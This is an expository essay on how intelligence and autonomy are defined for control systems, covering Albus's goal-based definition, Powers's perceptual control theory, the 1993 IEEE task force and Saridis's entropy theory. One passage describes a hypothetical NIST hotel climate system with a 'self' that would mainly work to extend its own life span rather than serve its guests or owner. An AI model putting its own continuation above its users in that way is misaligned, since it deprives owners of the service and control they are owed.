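| Go left | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Go right | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

The robot must leave the room to deliver the medicine, so getting out supports its ultimate goal. Going left makes getting out four times as likely, but going right is better for the patient. A designer who tests only whether the robot gets out will choose the wrong rule, and more patients will go without their medicine even though the robot passes the test.

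Learning can make this worse. Albus describes learning from reward as positive feedback, because the more rewarding a task is, the more often the system selects it, and each selection strengthens the tendency. He warns that this feedback can produce "effects like addiction" without something like fatigue, boredom or satiety to counteract it. The system then achieves one subgoal over and over while its ultimate goal suffers.

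The definition also does not specify where subgoals come from. Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist on the advisory board, objected that an intelligent device must be able to create its own. Albus did not include this requirement in the definition, but the mechanism he proposed for intelligent behaviour does generate subgoals.

### Four elements in layers

According to Albus, an intelligent system has four elements. *Sensory processing* recognises objects and events by comparing what the sensors detect with what the system predicted. The *world model* holds the system's best estimate of the state of its environment and can simulate what would happen next. *Behaviour generation* makes plans and carries them out. *Value judgment* works out the costs, risks and benefits of situations and plans.

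In the room with two doors, the process would go like this:

1. Sensory processing turns the raw signal into a reading: the left door appears to be unlocked.
2. The world model combines the reading with the sensor's record and stores a probability of 0.8 for the left door and 0.2 for the right.
3. Behaviour generation produces candidate plans, such as going left, going right or waiting.
4. The world model predicts the result of each plan.
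5. Value judgment scores the predicted results. If only getting out matters, going left scores highest. If the score depends on delivering the medicine, going right does.
6. Behaviour generation carries out the plan with the highest score and checks progress against it. If the door turns out to be locked, it switches at once to an emergency action prepared in advance, while its planner works on a replacement.

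The system updates its world model with the same kind of error correction a thermostat uses. It subtracts its prediction from the observation and adds a fraction of the difference to its estimate. The fraction depends on the estimated reliability of the sensor and of the prediction. If the model predicts that a wall is 60 centimetres away, the sensor reads 64 and the fraction is a quarter, the new estimate is 61.

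An agent can also reach a goal without this kind of planning. Albus (1979), in *Mechanisms of Planning and Problem Solving in the Brain*, contrasted planning with trying something and, if that fails, trying something else. He thought that ants, bees, fish, birds and mice did virtually no planning. He argued that planning raises the chance of succeeding at the first try. If the robot may try both doors, it will get out even if it starts with the wrong one, so the sensor only saves time. Planning matters most when the first mistake has serious consequences.

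Albus repeated the four elements in each of several layers. Each layer receives a task from the layer above, splits it into subtasks, which are the system's subgoals, and passes these down as commands. "Deliver the medicine" becomes "leave by the right door", which becomes a path across the floor, then a speed for each wheel, and finally a current for each motor. Each layer also has its own feedback, so the bottom layer can quickly correct for a slipping wheel, while a locked door requires a new plan from a higher layer. Albus suggested that this is how a person can drive to work while barely thinking about the details, because the lower layers handle them and leave the upper layers free.

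Each layer works on time and space scales about ten times larger than those of the layer below. It plans about ten times further ahead, remembers about ten times further back, reacts about ten times more slowly, and perceives and stores correspondingly less detail. Albus illustrated this with seven layers spanning intervals from three milliseconds to one day, though he admitted that both limits were arbitrary. *Engineering of Mind* (Albus, 2001) gives planning horizons for unmanned military vehicles, each 10 or 12 times as long as the one below it. The lowest layer plans the output of the motors 0.05 seconds ahead. The next plans steering and speed 0.5 seconds ahead, the third plans paths around obstacles 5 seconds ahead, and the fourth plans the vehicle's tasks 50 seconds ahead. Three further layers, which correspond to military units of increasing size, plan 10 minutes, 2 hours and 24 hours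 ahead.

Albus had two main reasons for the factor of ten. The first, from control engineering, is that when one feedback loop runs inside another, the pair tends to become unstable unless the inner loop is about ten times faster. The second is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If a planner has three options at each step, there are 59,049 possible plans of ten steps but about 5 × 10⁴⁷ plans of a hundred steps, far too many to search. With two layers, the upper one can choose among 59,049 plans of ten large steps, and the lower one can then choose among 59,049 ways of carrying out the first large step. Together they look a hundred small steps ahead after examining fewer than 120,000 plans. However, the upper layer may choose a large step that looks good in outline but proves impossible in detail, which is one reason the system has to keep replanning.

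The planning argument supports any factor small enough to keep each search manageable, and the stability argument is a rule of thumb, so neither requires a factor of exactly ten.

### Degrees of intelligence

If a thermostat and Einstein are both intelligent, the definition has to allow for degrees. Albus names three things that determine them:

- the computing power of the system's brain or computer;
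- the sophistication of the methods it uses for the four elements and for communication between them;
- the information and values stored in its memory.

The factors in this list are causes of intelligence, but they don't combine into a measure of it. A fast robot with a poor map may do worse than a slow robot with a good one, and the list doesn't show how to weigh computing power against map quality. To compare the two robots, an engineer has to return to the definition and measure how often each one succeeds.

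Stored information is the most disputable item. Laird followed the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who defined intelligence as the ability to use the knowledge one has. On that view, a system that lacks knowledge is ignorant, while one that has knowledge but doesn't use it is stupid. Albus instead counted the knowledge itself as part of intelligence, and he thought that success in complex tasks usually depends more on knowledge than on skill at planning. He gave the example of steel, which took humanity many millennia to discover how to make, though people of ordinary intelligence can now follow the recipe.

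The example also shows that if making steel is the only goal, his definition cannot rank the person who discovered the recipe above someone who follows it. The follower acts just as appropriately and may succeed more often. Ashby dealt with the same difficulty by counting the information that a machine's designer had put into it. The distinction between discovering and following a recipe matters to a scientist who wants to know where the ability came from, but not to an engineer buying a furnace controller.

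Albus held that a system can be intelligent without learning, because stored knowledge is enough, and that it needs to learn only to become more intelligent through experience. He assumed that many creatures act intelligently by instinct alone.

He called his claims about the four elements, the tenfold steps and the sources of degrees "theorems", but he used the word for statements that he felt existing logical methods or evidence could establish. Most are unproved, as he says. He does prove two about maps, including one on how to convert an observer's view of the surroundings into a map of the ground.

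Engineers at NIST and elsewhere had by then used versions of the layered design in laboratory robots, an automated factory and undersea vehicles. This is good evidence that the design works as engineering, but much weaker evidence about brains. Albus thought that insects almost certainly lack separate parts for modelling and planning, and that the wiring of their nervous systems does both implicitly. On that reading, insects fit the claim that every intelligent system has the four elements, but the claim becomes very hard to test, because almost any circuit that produces successful behaviour could count as containing them.

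## Who sets the criteria of success

A robot that follows its sensor to the unlocked door acts appropriately only because someone wants it to leave the room. Albus stated explicitly that a system's criteria of success and its ultimate goal both come from outside the system. Designers, programmers and operators supply them for a machine. An organism's ultimate goal is to propagate its genes, and its criteria of success come from natural selection.

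This claim can mean three things. It can be about the goal's *origin*, the person or process that produced it. It can be about the goal's *representation*, whatever stores it now, such as a dial setting, a line of code or a nerve signal. Or it can be about the *judge*, whoever decides whether the system has succeeded.

The resident of a house sets the thermostat to 65°F and decides whether the room is comfortable, so the origin and the judge of the criterion are both outside the device, although the thermostat stores the setting. A spot-welding robot stores even less of its ultimate goal. It stores the path of its welding arm, and only the factory's engineers know that the car body has to hold together for ten years.

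### Three hard cases

Suppose a parent writes a chess program that tries to lose, so that a child can enjoy winning. The table compares the program with a player who chooses legal moves at random. Each plays 100 games against the child.

| Player | Losses | Draws | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program built to lose | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Random player | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The program succeeds in 90 games by the parent's criterion, which is 30 more than expected by chance. It succeeds in 2 games by a tournament referee's criterion, which is 8 fewer than expected by chance. Counting bits of selection can't determine which criterion to use, because choosing the worst move takes as many bits as choosing the best.

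Most people would side with the parent, because the parent created the goal and the program's own scoring of moves reflects it. A mathematician who chooses to have no children and proves an important theorem is a harder case. If the ultimate goal is gene propagation, having no children is about as inappropriate as an action can be. The theorem doesn't make up for it, because in Albus's definition subgoals count only if they support the ultimate goal. Yet Albus wanted his definition to include writing a poem, playing the violin and inventing a computer.

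He could reply that intelligence also helps groups to survive, so the theorem may benefit the mathematician's relatives. But few theorems do, and nobody thinks less of a proof for that reason. His claim is more plausible if it is about the origin of intelligence. Natural selection produced brains capable of mathematics, presumably because related abilities once helped people to survive and reproduce. A mathematician can still pursue something else today, and other mathematicians can still judge the proof. But he would then have to give up the idea that natural selection sets the criterion for everything a person does.

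In natural selection, some genes become more common and others rarer, but nobody judges the result against a standard either. A biologist who counts the mathematician's decision as a failure has chosen reproduction as the criterion, which makes sense for explaining why traits spread but not for assessing proofs.

The third case is a machine with a new owner. A chocolate factory uses a controller to hold a tank at 88°F, then sells the controller to a farmer, who fits it to an incubator. Hens' eggs need about 99.5°F, but the farmer forgets to change the setting. The controller holds the incubator at 88°F as reliably as it held the tank, and the eggs fail to hatch.

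| System | Goal it stores | Who sees success | Who sees failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Losing | The parent | A tournament referee |
| Mathematician | Proving theorems | Other mathematicians | A biologist counting descendants |
| Controller left at 88°F | 88°F | The chocolate maker | The farmer |

Albus names designers and operators together and doesn't say whose criterion applies when they disagree. The farmer's criterion is the one that matters for the eggs. But before calling the controller poor, an engineer would turn the dial to 99.5°F and test it again, because the first result shows only that the controller was set to a different goal from the farmer's.

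### Reference values inside organisms

In all three cases, the judge whose criterion matches the system's stored goal gives the favourable verdict. William T. Powers, who founded *perceptual control theory*, thought that psychologists studying organisms should start from that stored goal. According to his theory, animals and people act to keep what they perceive close to reference values that they set themselves.

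Processes inside an organism set its reference values, and an observer can only infer them from the states the organism maintains. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* for obscuring this. The diagram shows an arrow labelled "input" entering the control loop, which psychologists took to be a stimulus reaching the senses. The arrow is actually the reference value, which engineers draw as an input because people operate artificial control systems from outside, by setting a dial.

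The reference value matters so much because of how a feedback loop works. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive an equation for a loop that has settled down, which one can write as

p = [G/(1 + G)] r + [1/(1 + G)] d

Here p is the perception, r is the reference value, and d is the effect the disturbance would have on the perception if nothing opposed it. G is the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly a signal affects itself in one trip around the loop. If G is 100, the perception settles at 100/101 of r plus 1/101 of d, as in the cruise control on a hill. The reference value therefore almost entirely determines what the system ends up perceiving.

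Powers tested the idea on people. Each subject held a stick that moved a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a random disturbance that the subject could detect only through the bar's movement. When Powers asked practised subjects to keep the bar level with the centre of the screen, their error was typically about 2% of the full range. He then asked them to hold it in "some other position", and they did equally well. He concluded that the subjects had set the reference value themselves, since neither the apparatus nor the experimenter had specified it.

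In a later experiment the screen showed four bars, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Subjects chose one bar and held it steady while the other three wandered. To find out which bar a subject had chosen, Powers calculated how much each should have varied, given the disturbances and the stick's movements, and compared this with how much it did vary. The chosen bar varied far less than chance could reasonably explain. When he covered it with cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others had no effect.

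Powers called this method the *test for the controlled quantity*. It also works on a soldier standing at attention, an example from a 1973 article reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989). A sideways force of one kilogram should lift a limp arm about 30 degrees. If the soldier's arm moves only one degree, the soldier is probably controlling its position. Powers and colleagues describe a computer program that automates a similar test. A person uses one slider to keep the position, shape or orientation of a ball constant, though the slider affects all three. The program works out which one the person meant to control, and is "almost never wrong".

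An experimenter can test for an internal goal by slightly disturbing a quantity and seeing whether the system counteracts the change. This weakens the argument that success needs external criteria because nobody can check an internal goal. If the mathematician resists whenever relatives press for children, for example, the test might show that the mathematician is controlling the number of children, with a reference value of zero.

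However, the test shows only that a system represents a goal, not who chose it. A soldier ordered to stand at attention resists the push just as a volunteer does, and a thermostat would also pass, although somebody else chose its setting. The experimenter must also guess which quantity to disturb. This is easy for the position of an arm, but it is hard to think of a gentle disturbance that would show whether someone is controlling their progress toward a proof.

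### The goal at the top

Suppose an officer orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The soldier's arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it moves to follow the helicopter. Powers explains this with two control loops. The upper loop keeps the arm pointing at the helicopter by changing the reference value of the lower loop, which controls the arm's position. The lower loop therefore gets its goal from another loop inside the soldier. The reason the soldier points lies at a still higher level, perhaps obeying orders, and one can then ask why the soldier obeys.

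Machines with layers like Albus's work the same way. The NIST white paper of 2000 asked who creates the goal for the top level of such a machine, and whether a system can form a goal internally. Its list of the features of intelligent systems included a place for an "unknown feature" that would answer these questions. The white paper suggested that this feature might be internal feedback, like that behind attention and intention in animals. Such feedback might explain how a machine could maintain or revise a goal, but it leaves open where the machine would get its first one.

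The top level of a finite hierarchy has no higher level to supply its goal. Someone outside the system must supply it, or it must be built in from the start, or it must form through a process that does not itself pursue a goal. For machines, Albus chose to have someone outside supply the goal. For organisms, Powers held that the highest reference values are inherited conditions for survival. When an organism fails to maintain these conditions, it reorganises its lower control systems until it maintains them better. He described organisms as self-determined at every level except the highest.

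Powers therefore agreed with Albus that the top-level goals come from natural selection, but disagreed that they amount to gene propagation. In Powers's theory a system can control only what it senses, and an animal can sense hunger, cold and injury but not how many copies of its genes will exist in a century. This explains the mathematician better than Albus's version does, because a person can meet every inherited need and have no children. But Powers also thought that the list of inherited human needs probably goes well beyond food and water, and he wouldn't rule out even "self-actualization". If the list can include that, the theory can fit almost any behaviour unless someone tests for each need separately.

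Two psychologists replied to the 1973 article, and *Living Control Systems* reprints their letters. William Baum of Harvard argued that behaviourists had already explained purpose in the same way, through the effect of consequences on later behaviour. Hayne Reese pointed out that in Powers's model the reference value and the sensed input completely determine the response, so being "self-determined" does not imply free will. Reese is right. The organism stores the goal and acts on it, but the goal still has causes, some of them outside the organism.

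An organism still differs from a thermostat in practice. Anyone can reset a thermostat, but as Powers noted, setting a person's goals against their will requires the power to withhold something they have an inherited need for, and people often learn to get around such pressure.

A machine could have a similar independence. NIST imagined a hotel climate system that learns the guests' habits and schedules its own equipment. The white paper called such a system "subserviently autonomous" because it controls its own behaviour but takes all its goals from its users. A version with a "self" would try to satisfy the guests and the owner, but would mainly work to extend its own life span. The top-level goal stored in that machine would serve neither the guests nor the owner, although it might still have come from the designers.

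### Goals that nobody gives in advance

In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels criticise definitions of intelligence that measure how well an agent achieves goals. They argue that an agent given a goal is given a problem that someone has already formulated, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when problems and goals form without anyone supplying them.

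Weinbaum and Veitas also object that such definitions assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. When two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, the goals of both may take shape as they interact. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore ask what it means to *become* intelligent. They call this process *open-ended intelligence*, in which a system gradually makes sense of a world while its boundaries and goals emerge. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk, since nothing a baby says is clear at first.

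A "universal goal" that includes every goal would avoid favouring particular ones, but Weinbaum and Veitas call it absurd because whatever helps with some goals hinders others. A short calculation supports them. For any action, the probabilities of reaching and not reaching a goal add up to 1, so if a judge gives every goal the same weight as its opposite, every action scores an average of 0.5. The robot that follows its sensor then does no better than the robot that does the opposite of what its sensor indicates. An action can therefore be appropriate only if somebody prefers some goals to others. This doesn't count against using a wide selection of goals, as long as it leaves some out or gives them less weight.

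Nobody can measure open-ended intelligence, and Weinbaum and Veitas accept that it can never be "spoken of clearly". Snowflakes and river deltas also organise themselves and acquire boundaries. Without a criterion of success, it is hard to explain why they are not intelligent, or why a baby is more intelligent than a river.

A defender could point to research, where no existing criterion can assess a mathematician's new kind of question, but colleagues can judge it twenty years later by the theorems it led to. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on fixing every goal in advance. It is still compatible with the part of Albus's claim that places the judge outside the system, because the colleagues are outside judges.

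### Goals and observers

The AI pioneer John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, liked this definition but asked how anyone can tell whether a system has a goal. According to Matuschak's reading notes, *Rich Sutton*, he took his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: having a goal depends on the relation between a system and an observer. For Sutton, a system is goal-seeking if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A resident understands a thermostat best as something that tries to keep the room warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

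Dennett called the resident's approach the *intentional stance*. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) explains this as predicting what a system will do by treating it as having information and goals. The alternatives are to predict from its physics or its design. On this view an observer does more than judge success, because without an observer's strategy for prediction there is no fact about whether the system has a goal.

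This doesn't allow observers to assign any goal they like. An observer who assumes that the parent's chess program is trying to lose will usually predict its moves correctly, while one who assumes that it is trying to win will keep getting them wrong. A random player would choose the worst of 30 moves ten times in a row only about once in 590 trillion attempts. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a formal method for this kind of comparison, developed by Orseau and colleagues (2018). The method calculates the probability that a system is well described as an "agent" rather than a "device", though they tested it only in small grid worlds.

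Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, note that a tennis player's goal remains ambiguous, since the player may be trying to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within a certain time. They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and shows only how well a model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise treats goals as an optional perspective and develops mathematics for it. By contrast, *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) argues that the predictive success of explanations in terms of goals is a reason to accept goals as real, just as physicists accept electrons because theories that include them predict well.

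An engineer can often leave this dispute unresolved, because both sides would use the same evidence to choose between goals. For example, to learn whether the tennis player wants to win by a large margin, either side would watch how the player plays when comfortably ahead.

Sutton's definition conflicts with Albus's requirement that a machine stay intelligent after someone has explained it. If a technician can predict everything a thermostat does from its parts, the thermostat may no longer count as having a goal under Sutton's definition. mkschleg, in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a summary of a 2020 paper by Sutton, writes that the mechanistic view removes "the mirage of intelligence". Sutton could answer that the usefulness of ascribing a goal depends on the task as well as on the observer's knowledge, since even a technician who repairs thermostats chooses a setting at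 home by thinking about the temperature it will maintain.

In practice, Sutton's view of machines is close to Albus's. In the abstract of a talk, Sutton (2023) describes goals as maximising a reward, a number that the agent receives from outside, and adds that the agent also sets subproblems for itself.

### Public checks and conflicting verdicts

An external criterion lets people agree on whether a system succeeded even if they disagree about what happens inside it. Two inspectors who count the evenings on which a room stays within two degrees of 65°F should get the same number. An external criterion also prevents a system from passing every test by adopting whatever it was going to do anyway as its goal. Powers could reply that his test prevents this too, because a system resists when an experimenter pushes a quantity away from a real reference value, but not from a goal that someone made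 up afterwards.

The drawback is that the same behaviour can count as intelligent or not, depending on the criterion. In NIST's hotel example, suppose one schedule leads to 3 complaints a week and uses 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, while another leads to 7 complaints and uses 400. The guests will prefer the first, but an owner who can tolerate up to 10 complaints and wants to save energy will prefer the second. The white paper also considers a vehicle that pursues its goal until it is destroyed. The vehicle fails if the criterion is survival, but it may have saved the rest of its squad. The white paper proposes the rate of acquiring knowledge as a higher criterion for such cases, but an owner who needs the vehicle back has no reason to accept it.

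Lawrence Fogel, an engineer who contributed to the white paper, concluded that performance is always relative to the point of view of "some social entity", so there can be no absolute metric. Supporters of external criteria can accept this and state the criterion in the verdict, just as a speed is stated relative to something. The parent and the referee can then agree that the chess program is good at losing to a child and bad at winning tournaments. Such a verdict is meaningful only if the judge fixes the criterion before the trial, because afterwards a judge can find a criterion to fit any behaviour.

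A criterion fixed in advance can still mislead a tester who ignores the goal stored in the system. In the tracking experiment, a subject who deliberately holds the bar above the centre appears to make a constant error. Powers similarly describes a pilot who keeps the artificial horizon off its mark while deliberately losing altitude. Both perform badly by the tester's criterion but have excellent control. Before treating such a failure as a lack of ability, the tester should use the test for the controlled quantity to find out what the system is trying to do. If it is pursuing another goal, the tester can change that goal, by turning a dial or persuading the subject, and repeat the trial.

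## How control engineers define and test intelligent systems

By the early 1990s, many people used "intelligent control" for any controller that contained a neural network or *fuzzy logic*, a method of reasoning with statements that can be partly true, so control engineers had a practical reason to agree on a definition. In May 1993 the Control Systems Society of the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, set up a task force to define the term. Its chair, Antsaklis, reported the conclusions in *Defining Intelligent Control* (1993).

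The task force had to describe intelligent control systems well enough for engineers to tell them from conventional ones. It also had to explain the role of control in intelligent systems and identify problems that only intelligent methods could solve. Its 13 members, including Albus, did not try to define intelligence in general.

They used a steel mill to explain how intelligent control differs from conventional control. A conventional controller holds the rollers at a set speed. An intelligent control system might also choose that speed, based on the waiting orders, the maintenance schedule and the available machines, and detect when a machine fails.

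The task force adopted Albus's definition almost word for word as its general characterisation, and accepted that under this definition even a thermostat has a low level of intelligence. But people usually call a system intelligent only when the level is fairly high, so the task force settled on a stricter working definition. An intelligent system must adapt to large, unanticipated changes, which makes learning essential. It must do so with a high degree of autonomy, and it must handle complexity, usually through a layered structure.

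A thermostat fails this stricter definition, and so would an animal that acted purely on instinct. Yet Albus repeats in his own contribution to the report that a system can be intelligent without learning. The working definition is compatible with this claim only if it describes just the upper part of his scale.

### Four alternative definitions

The task force also printed four alternatives, labelled A to D.

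- A: Machine intelligence is the process of analysing and organising data and converting it into knowledge, which means structured information that removes uncertainty about a specific task.
- B: A system is intelligent if it organises its own controller according to a principle that it holds internally.
- C: Intelligence emerges when a system applies three procedures to its input: focusing attention, searching through combinations, and generalising.
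- D: An intelligent control system can achieve a high-level goal autonomously although its components, goals, control rules or model of the thing it controls are incomplete, either because the designers lacked the knowledge or because something changed unexpectedly.

Definition C reflects the views of Meystel, who was also on the task force. For example, a hospital delivery robot might attend only to the part of the building between itself and the ward, group a thousand laser readings into one object, a trolley, and search for a route around it. Applying the same procedures to the grouped objects gives a coarser description, and further rounds produce more layers. Like Albus, Meystel wanted layers because they keep computation manageable.

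To see where the definitions disagree, suppose the hospital has two programs for this robot. One, the planner, works as just described, but its steering rule never changes. The other, the self-tuner, cannot plan. It follows a painted line to the ward, uses its steering errors to estimate how each wheel responds, and recalculates its steering rule as the wheels wear.

| Definition | Planner | Self-tuner |
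|---|---|---|
| Albus's | Yes, if it delivers more often than a stated baseline | Yes, on the same condition |
| A | Yes, it turns laser readings into knowledge about the route | Yes, it turns steering errors into knowledge about the wheels |
| B | No, engineers organised its controller | Yes, it redesigns its steering rule to keep errors small |
| C | Yes | No, it does not search |
| D | For a blocked corridor but not for a worn wheel | For a worn wheel but not for a blocked corridor |

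Each program is intelligent under one of definitions B and C but not under the other. Counting deliveries cannot settle the disagreement, because both definitions concern what happens inside the controller. Definition A is so broad that a computer satisfies it by turning weather measurements into a forecast, without acting on anything. Laird, however, in one of the letters that Meystel collected, called intelligence without action meaningless.

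D is the most useful of the four for testing, because an engineer can block a corridor or fit a worn wheel and see whether the medicine still arrives. It is also the closest to Albus's definition, since both concern reaching a goal under uncertainty. D adds the requirement that the designers have left something for the system to deal with.

### Saridis's intelligent machines

Definition A has a theory behind it. George Saridis, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, had worked since the 1970s on machines that could operate in uncertain surroundings with little human help. In *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*, he described a three-level version of the theory for robots that would build structures in space.

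The *organization* level receives a command and plans the task by joining basic actions and objects from a stock (find, strut, grasp, and so on) into a string. It has very little information about the current surroundings, but it has probabilities, learned from earlier attempts, for how well the elements go together. It picks the string with the lowest entropy, which Saridis identified with the sequence most likely to succeed, and may keep the second-best as a reserve.

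The *coordination* level divides the plan into tasks for particular parts of the robot. A dispatcher gets the strut's location from the vision coordinator, passes it to a planning coordinator that sets a path for the arm, and then sends the path to the motion coordinator. The *execution* level consists of the cameras, arms and motors, with their feedback loops. Results go back up to the higher levels, which use them to revise their probabilities.

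Saridis and Valavanis (1988) proposed entropy as a single measure for all three levels, and described intelligent control as the problem of minimising their total entropy.

Entropy fits a choice between uncertain plans fairly naturally. It is less obvious what it has to do with moving an arm, where engineers normally look for the control with the lowest cost, such as the least energy. Saridis connected the two by giving each possible control *u*, with cost V(u), a probability density

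p(u) = e^(−λ − μV(u))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and μ determines how strongly cost affects them. Taking logarithms gives

−ln p(u) = λ + μV(u)

The control with the lowest cost is therefore the most probable. Averaging both sides over all the controls gives the entropy, H = λ + μ × (average cost). For example, if there are only two controls, with costs of 1 and 3, and μ is 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The values of −ln p are then 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by 2, as the costs do.

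The algebra is correct, but the connection with uncertainty comes from the choice of formula. The 88% probability that the robot uses the first control was calculated from the costs, not observed in its behaviour, so at this level "minimise entropy" is another way of writing "minimise cost".

For the vision system, the entropy describes something measurable, which is how much the errors in locating an object and the time needed vary. Even there it can mislead. The formula for time includes only the variation and not the average, so a program that takes almost exactly ten minutes every time scores better than one that takes about a second, give or take a tenth. Halving the spread of the times also lowers the total by one bit, the same as halving the spread of the error in one direction, even for a robot that has plenty of time and must fit a strut to the nearest millimetre.

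The theory's best-known part is the principle of *increasing precision with decreasing intelligence*. Lower levels of the machine do more precise work and need less intelligence. Saridis argued that for a "passive task" the flow of knowledge through the machine must be constant, so a level with a smaller database needs more intelligence. As a rough illustration, suppose the flow equals the database size multiplied by the intelligence. If the flow is 1,000 units, a planner with 100 stored items needs an intelligence of 10, while an arm controller with 100,000 items needs only 0.01.

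Moed and Saridis write in *A Boltzmann machine for the organization of intelligent machines* that Saridis proposed the principle intuitively in 1979 and that it was derived in 1988. The argument from constant flow is doubtful for any machine with sensors at the bottom. Ashby's water-bath thermostat got most of its information from the bath rather than from its designer, and an arm that feels its way into a socket also takes in information that no higher level sent down. The principle also assigns low intelligence to a precise arm controller, however reliably it succeeds, so "intelligence" here means something different from what Albus means by it.

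The principle holds up better as design advice. If the upper levels exchange only short, abstract messages, the bulky data can stay with the hardware. The group at Rensselaer tried this by having NASA's centre in Houston direct the assembly of a truss in the New York laboratory over a telephone line. It worked, but Antsaklis notes that a human manager stood in for the organization level. The engineers had designed a neural network for that job but never built it. The trial is therefore good evidence for the two lower levels, but it provides no evidence for the theory of the organization level, which is supposed to be the most intelligent.

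### The designer's share of the credit

In a statement in the task force's report, Michael Lemmon of the University of Notre Dame argued that a system is intelligent to the extent that it works out for itself what its symbols stand for, which he called *symbol binding*. Suppose a controller switches on a cooler whenever the temperature enters a range labelled "TOO HOT", and the designer decided which temperatures belong in that range. Lemmon concluded that the designer is intelligent and the system is not. Definition B is based on this idea.

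Lemmon also concluded that intelligence is an internal property and not a kind of behaviour, so a tester cannot always detect it by watching and has to change the conditions. Suppose a greenhouse controller treats anything above 85°F as too hot, and the grower replaces the plants with a crop that wilts at 75°F. A controller that detects the wilting and lowers its threshold passes the test, while one with a fixed threshold keeps issuing orders that no longer make sense.

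But somebody also decided that the second controller should avoid wilting, and wrote its learning rule. If the designer gets the credit for supplying the threshold, the designer should also get it for supplying the rule that finds the threshold. By the same reasoning, natural selection would get the credit for a person's intelligence. Lemmon can avoid this conclusion by treating credit as a matter of degree, as he partly did, but then the fixed controller deserves some too, because it checks each minute which side of its preset threshold the greenhouse is on.

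The question of credit matters more to engineers when it concerns the future. A designer's interpretation holds only for the conditions the designer foresaw, and Lemmon's practical argument was that intelligent control is meant for systems that change unpredictably. A controller that has bound its own symbols once is more likely to do so again. Lemmon's test for this is still a test of behaviour, since the tester looks at what the controller does after the change. To that extent, B gives an engineer a reason to expect success under D, which is easier to check.

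Other members of the task force thought the word "intelligent" was itself the problem. Kevin Passino of Ohio State University wrote that "nothing magical is created" when engineers build an intelligent controller. He argued that anyone who can simulate the controller can write down equations for it, so engineers should test whether it performs better, and with more autonomy, than its conventional predecessors. Paul Werbos of the US National Science Foundation wanted to reserve "intelligent" for the main capabilities of the human brain, including the ability to learn symbolic reasoning. He suggested "smart control" for incremental improvements and held that no artificial system had true intelligent control in 1993.

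### Autonomy as goals and uncertainties

Antsaklis (2011) moved towards Passino's position in *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited*, treating autonomy as the goal and "intelligent" as a catchy description of some of the methods for reaching it. In that paper, a system is highly autonomous with respect to a goal if it needs little intervention from people or other systems. An ordinary feedback controller already has some autonomy, because it keeps a machine stable despite disturbances. An open-loop controller, such as the one that slowed down on the hill, lacks this autonomy.

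How autonomous a system is depends on where one draws its boundary. A car and its driver, taken as one system, are fully autonomous in keeping to a lane at a steady speed, but the car's control systems without the driver are only partly autonomous.

Antsaklis and Rahnama later defined autonomy, in *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy*, as the ability to attain a set of goals under a set of uncertainties. By this definition, one car is more autonomous than another if it can do everything the other can, in every condition the other can handle and in some others too. Many pairs of cars can't be ranked this way. For example, one car may keep its lane in wind, rain and fog, while another can also change lanes but only on a dry, calm day. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much the ability to change lanes is worth compared with the ability to drive in bad weather. The definition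 also needs a minimum success rate for a goal to count as attained. A car that stays in its lane on 95 of 100 foggy trips would meet some minimums and miss others, whereas Albus's definition can use the 0.95 directly.

Not all engineers define autonomy this way. The glossary of NIST's 2000 white paper includes definitions from Lawrence Fogel and T. Whalen. Fogel required an autonomous system to generate its own purposes, so a thermostat has some autonomy under Antsaklis's definition but none under Fogel's. Whalen called a system autonomous if circumstances are likely to arise in which nobody can predict what it will do. A roulette wheel seems to meet that definition, but Whalen made intelligence a separate condition, which requires people to be reasonably confident that the unpredictable action will tend towards success. This condition excludes the wheel and brings the definition back to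 Albus's criterion.

The 1993 report predicted that engineers might one day call intelligent control simply "control". According to the appendix to the article by Antsaklis and Rahnama, this happened. Albus had intended his definition to avoid this outcome.

### Grading controllers by what their designers did not know

Definition D allows for something to be incomplete but does not specify the degree. Wilson, Marchetti and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Control*, turned this into three scales, one each for knowledge of the environment, the controller and the goals. The scales run from level 0, where the designers knew everything relevant, to level 4, where they knew nothing.

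| Level | Environment | Controller | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete and precise model | Fixed settings | Designer sets them entirely |
| 1 | Complete model, with minor variations | Settings change during operation | System works to improve a reward or cost |
| 2 | Environment changes during operation | System handles unknown faults in sensors or motors | Specific goals change under a fixed overall goal |
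| 3 | Poorly understood physics | System changes its own structure | Abstract goals with no clear measure |
| 4 | No model | No known structure at the start | No knowledge of the goals |

The environment scale has a mathematical basis. Engineers describe a controlled system by an equation of the form

ẋ = f(x, u)

where x is the system's state, u is the control, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. For a car, x could be the speed and u the throttle. At level 0 the designers know f precisely. At level 2 the equation becomes ẋ = f(x, u, A(t)), where the quantities A change over time, as the car's weight does when passengers get in. At level 3 they know f itself only roughly.

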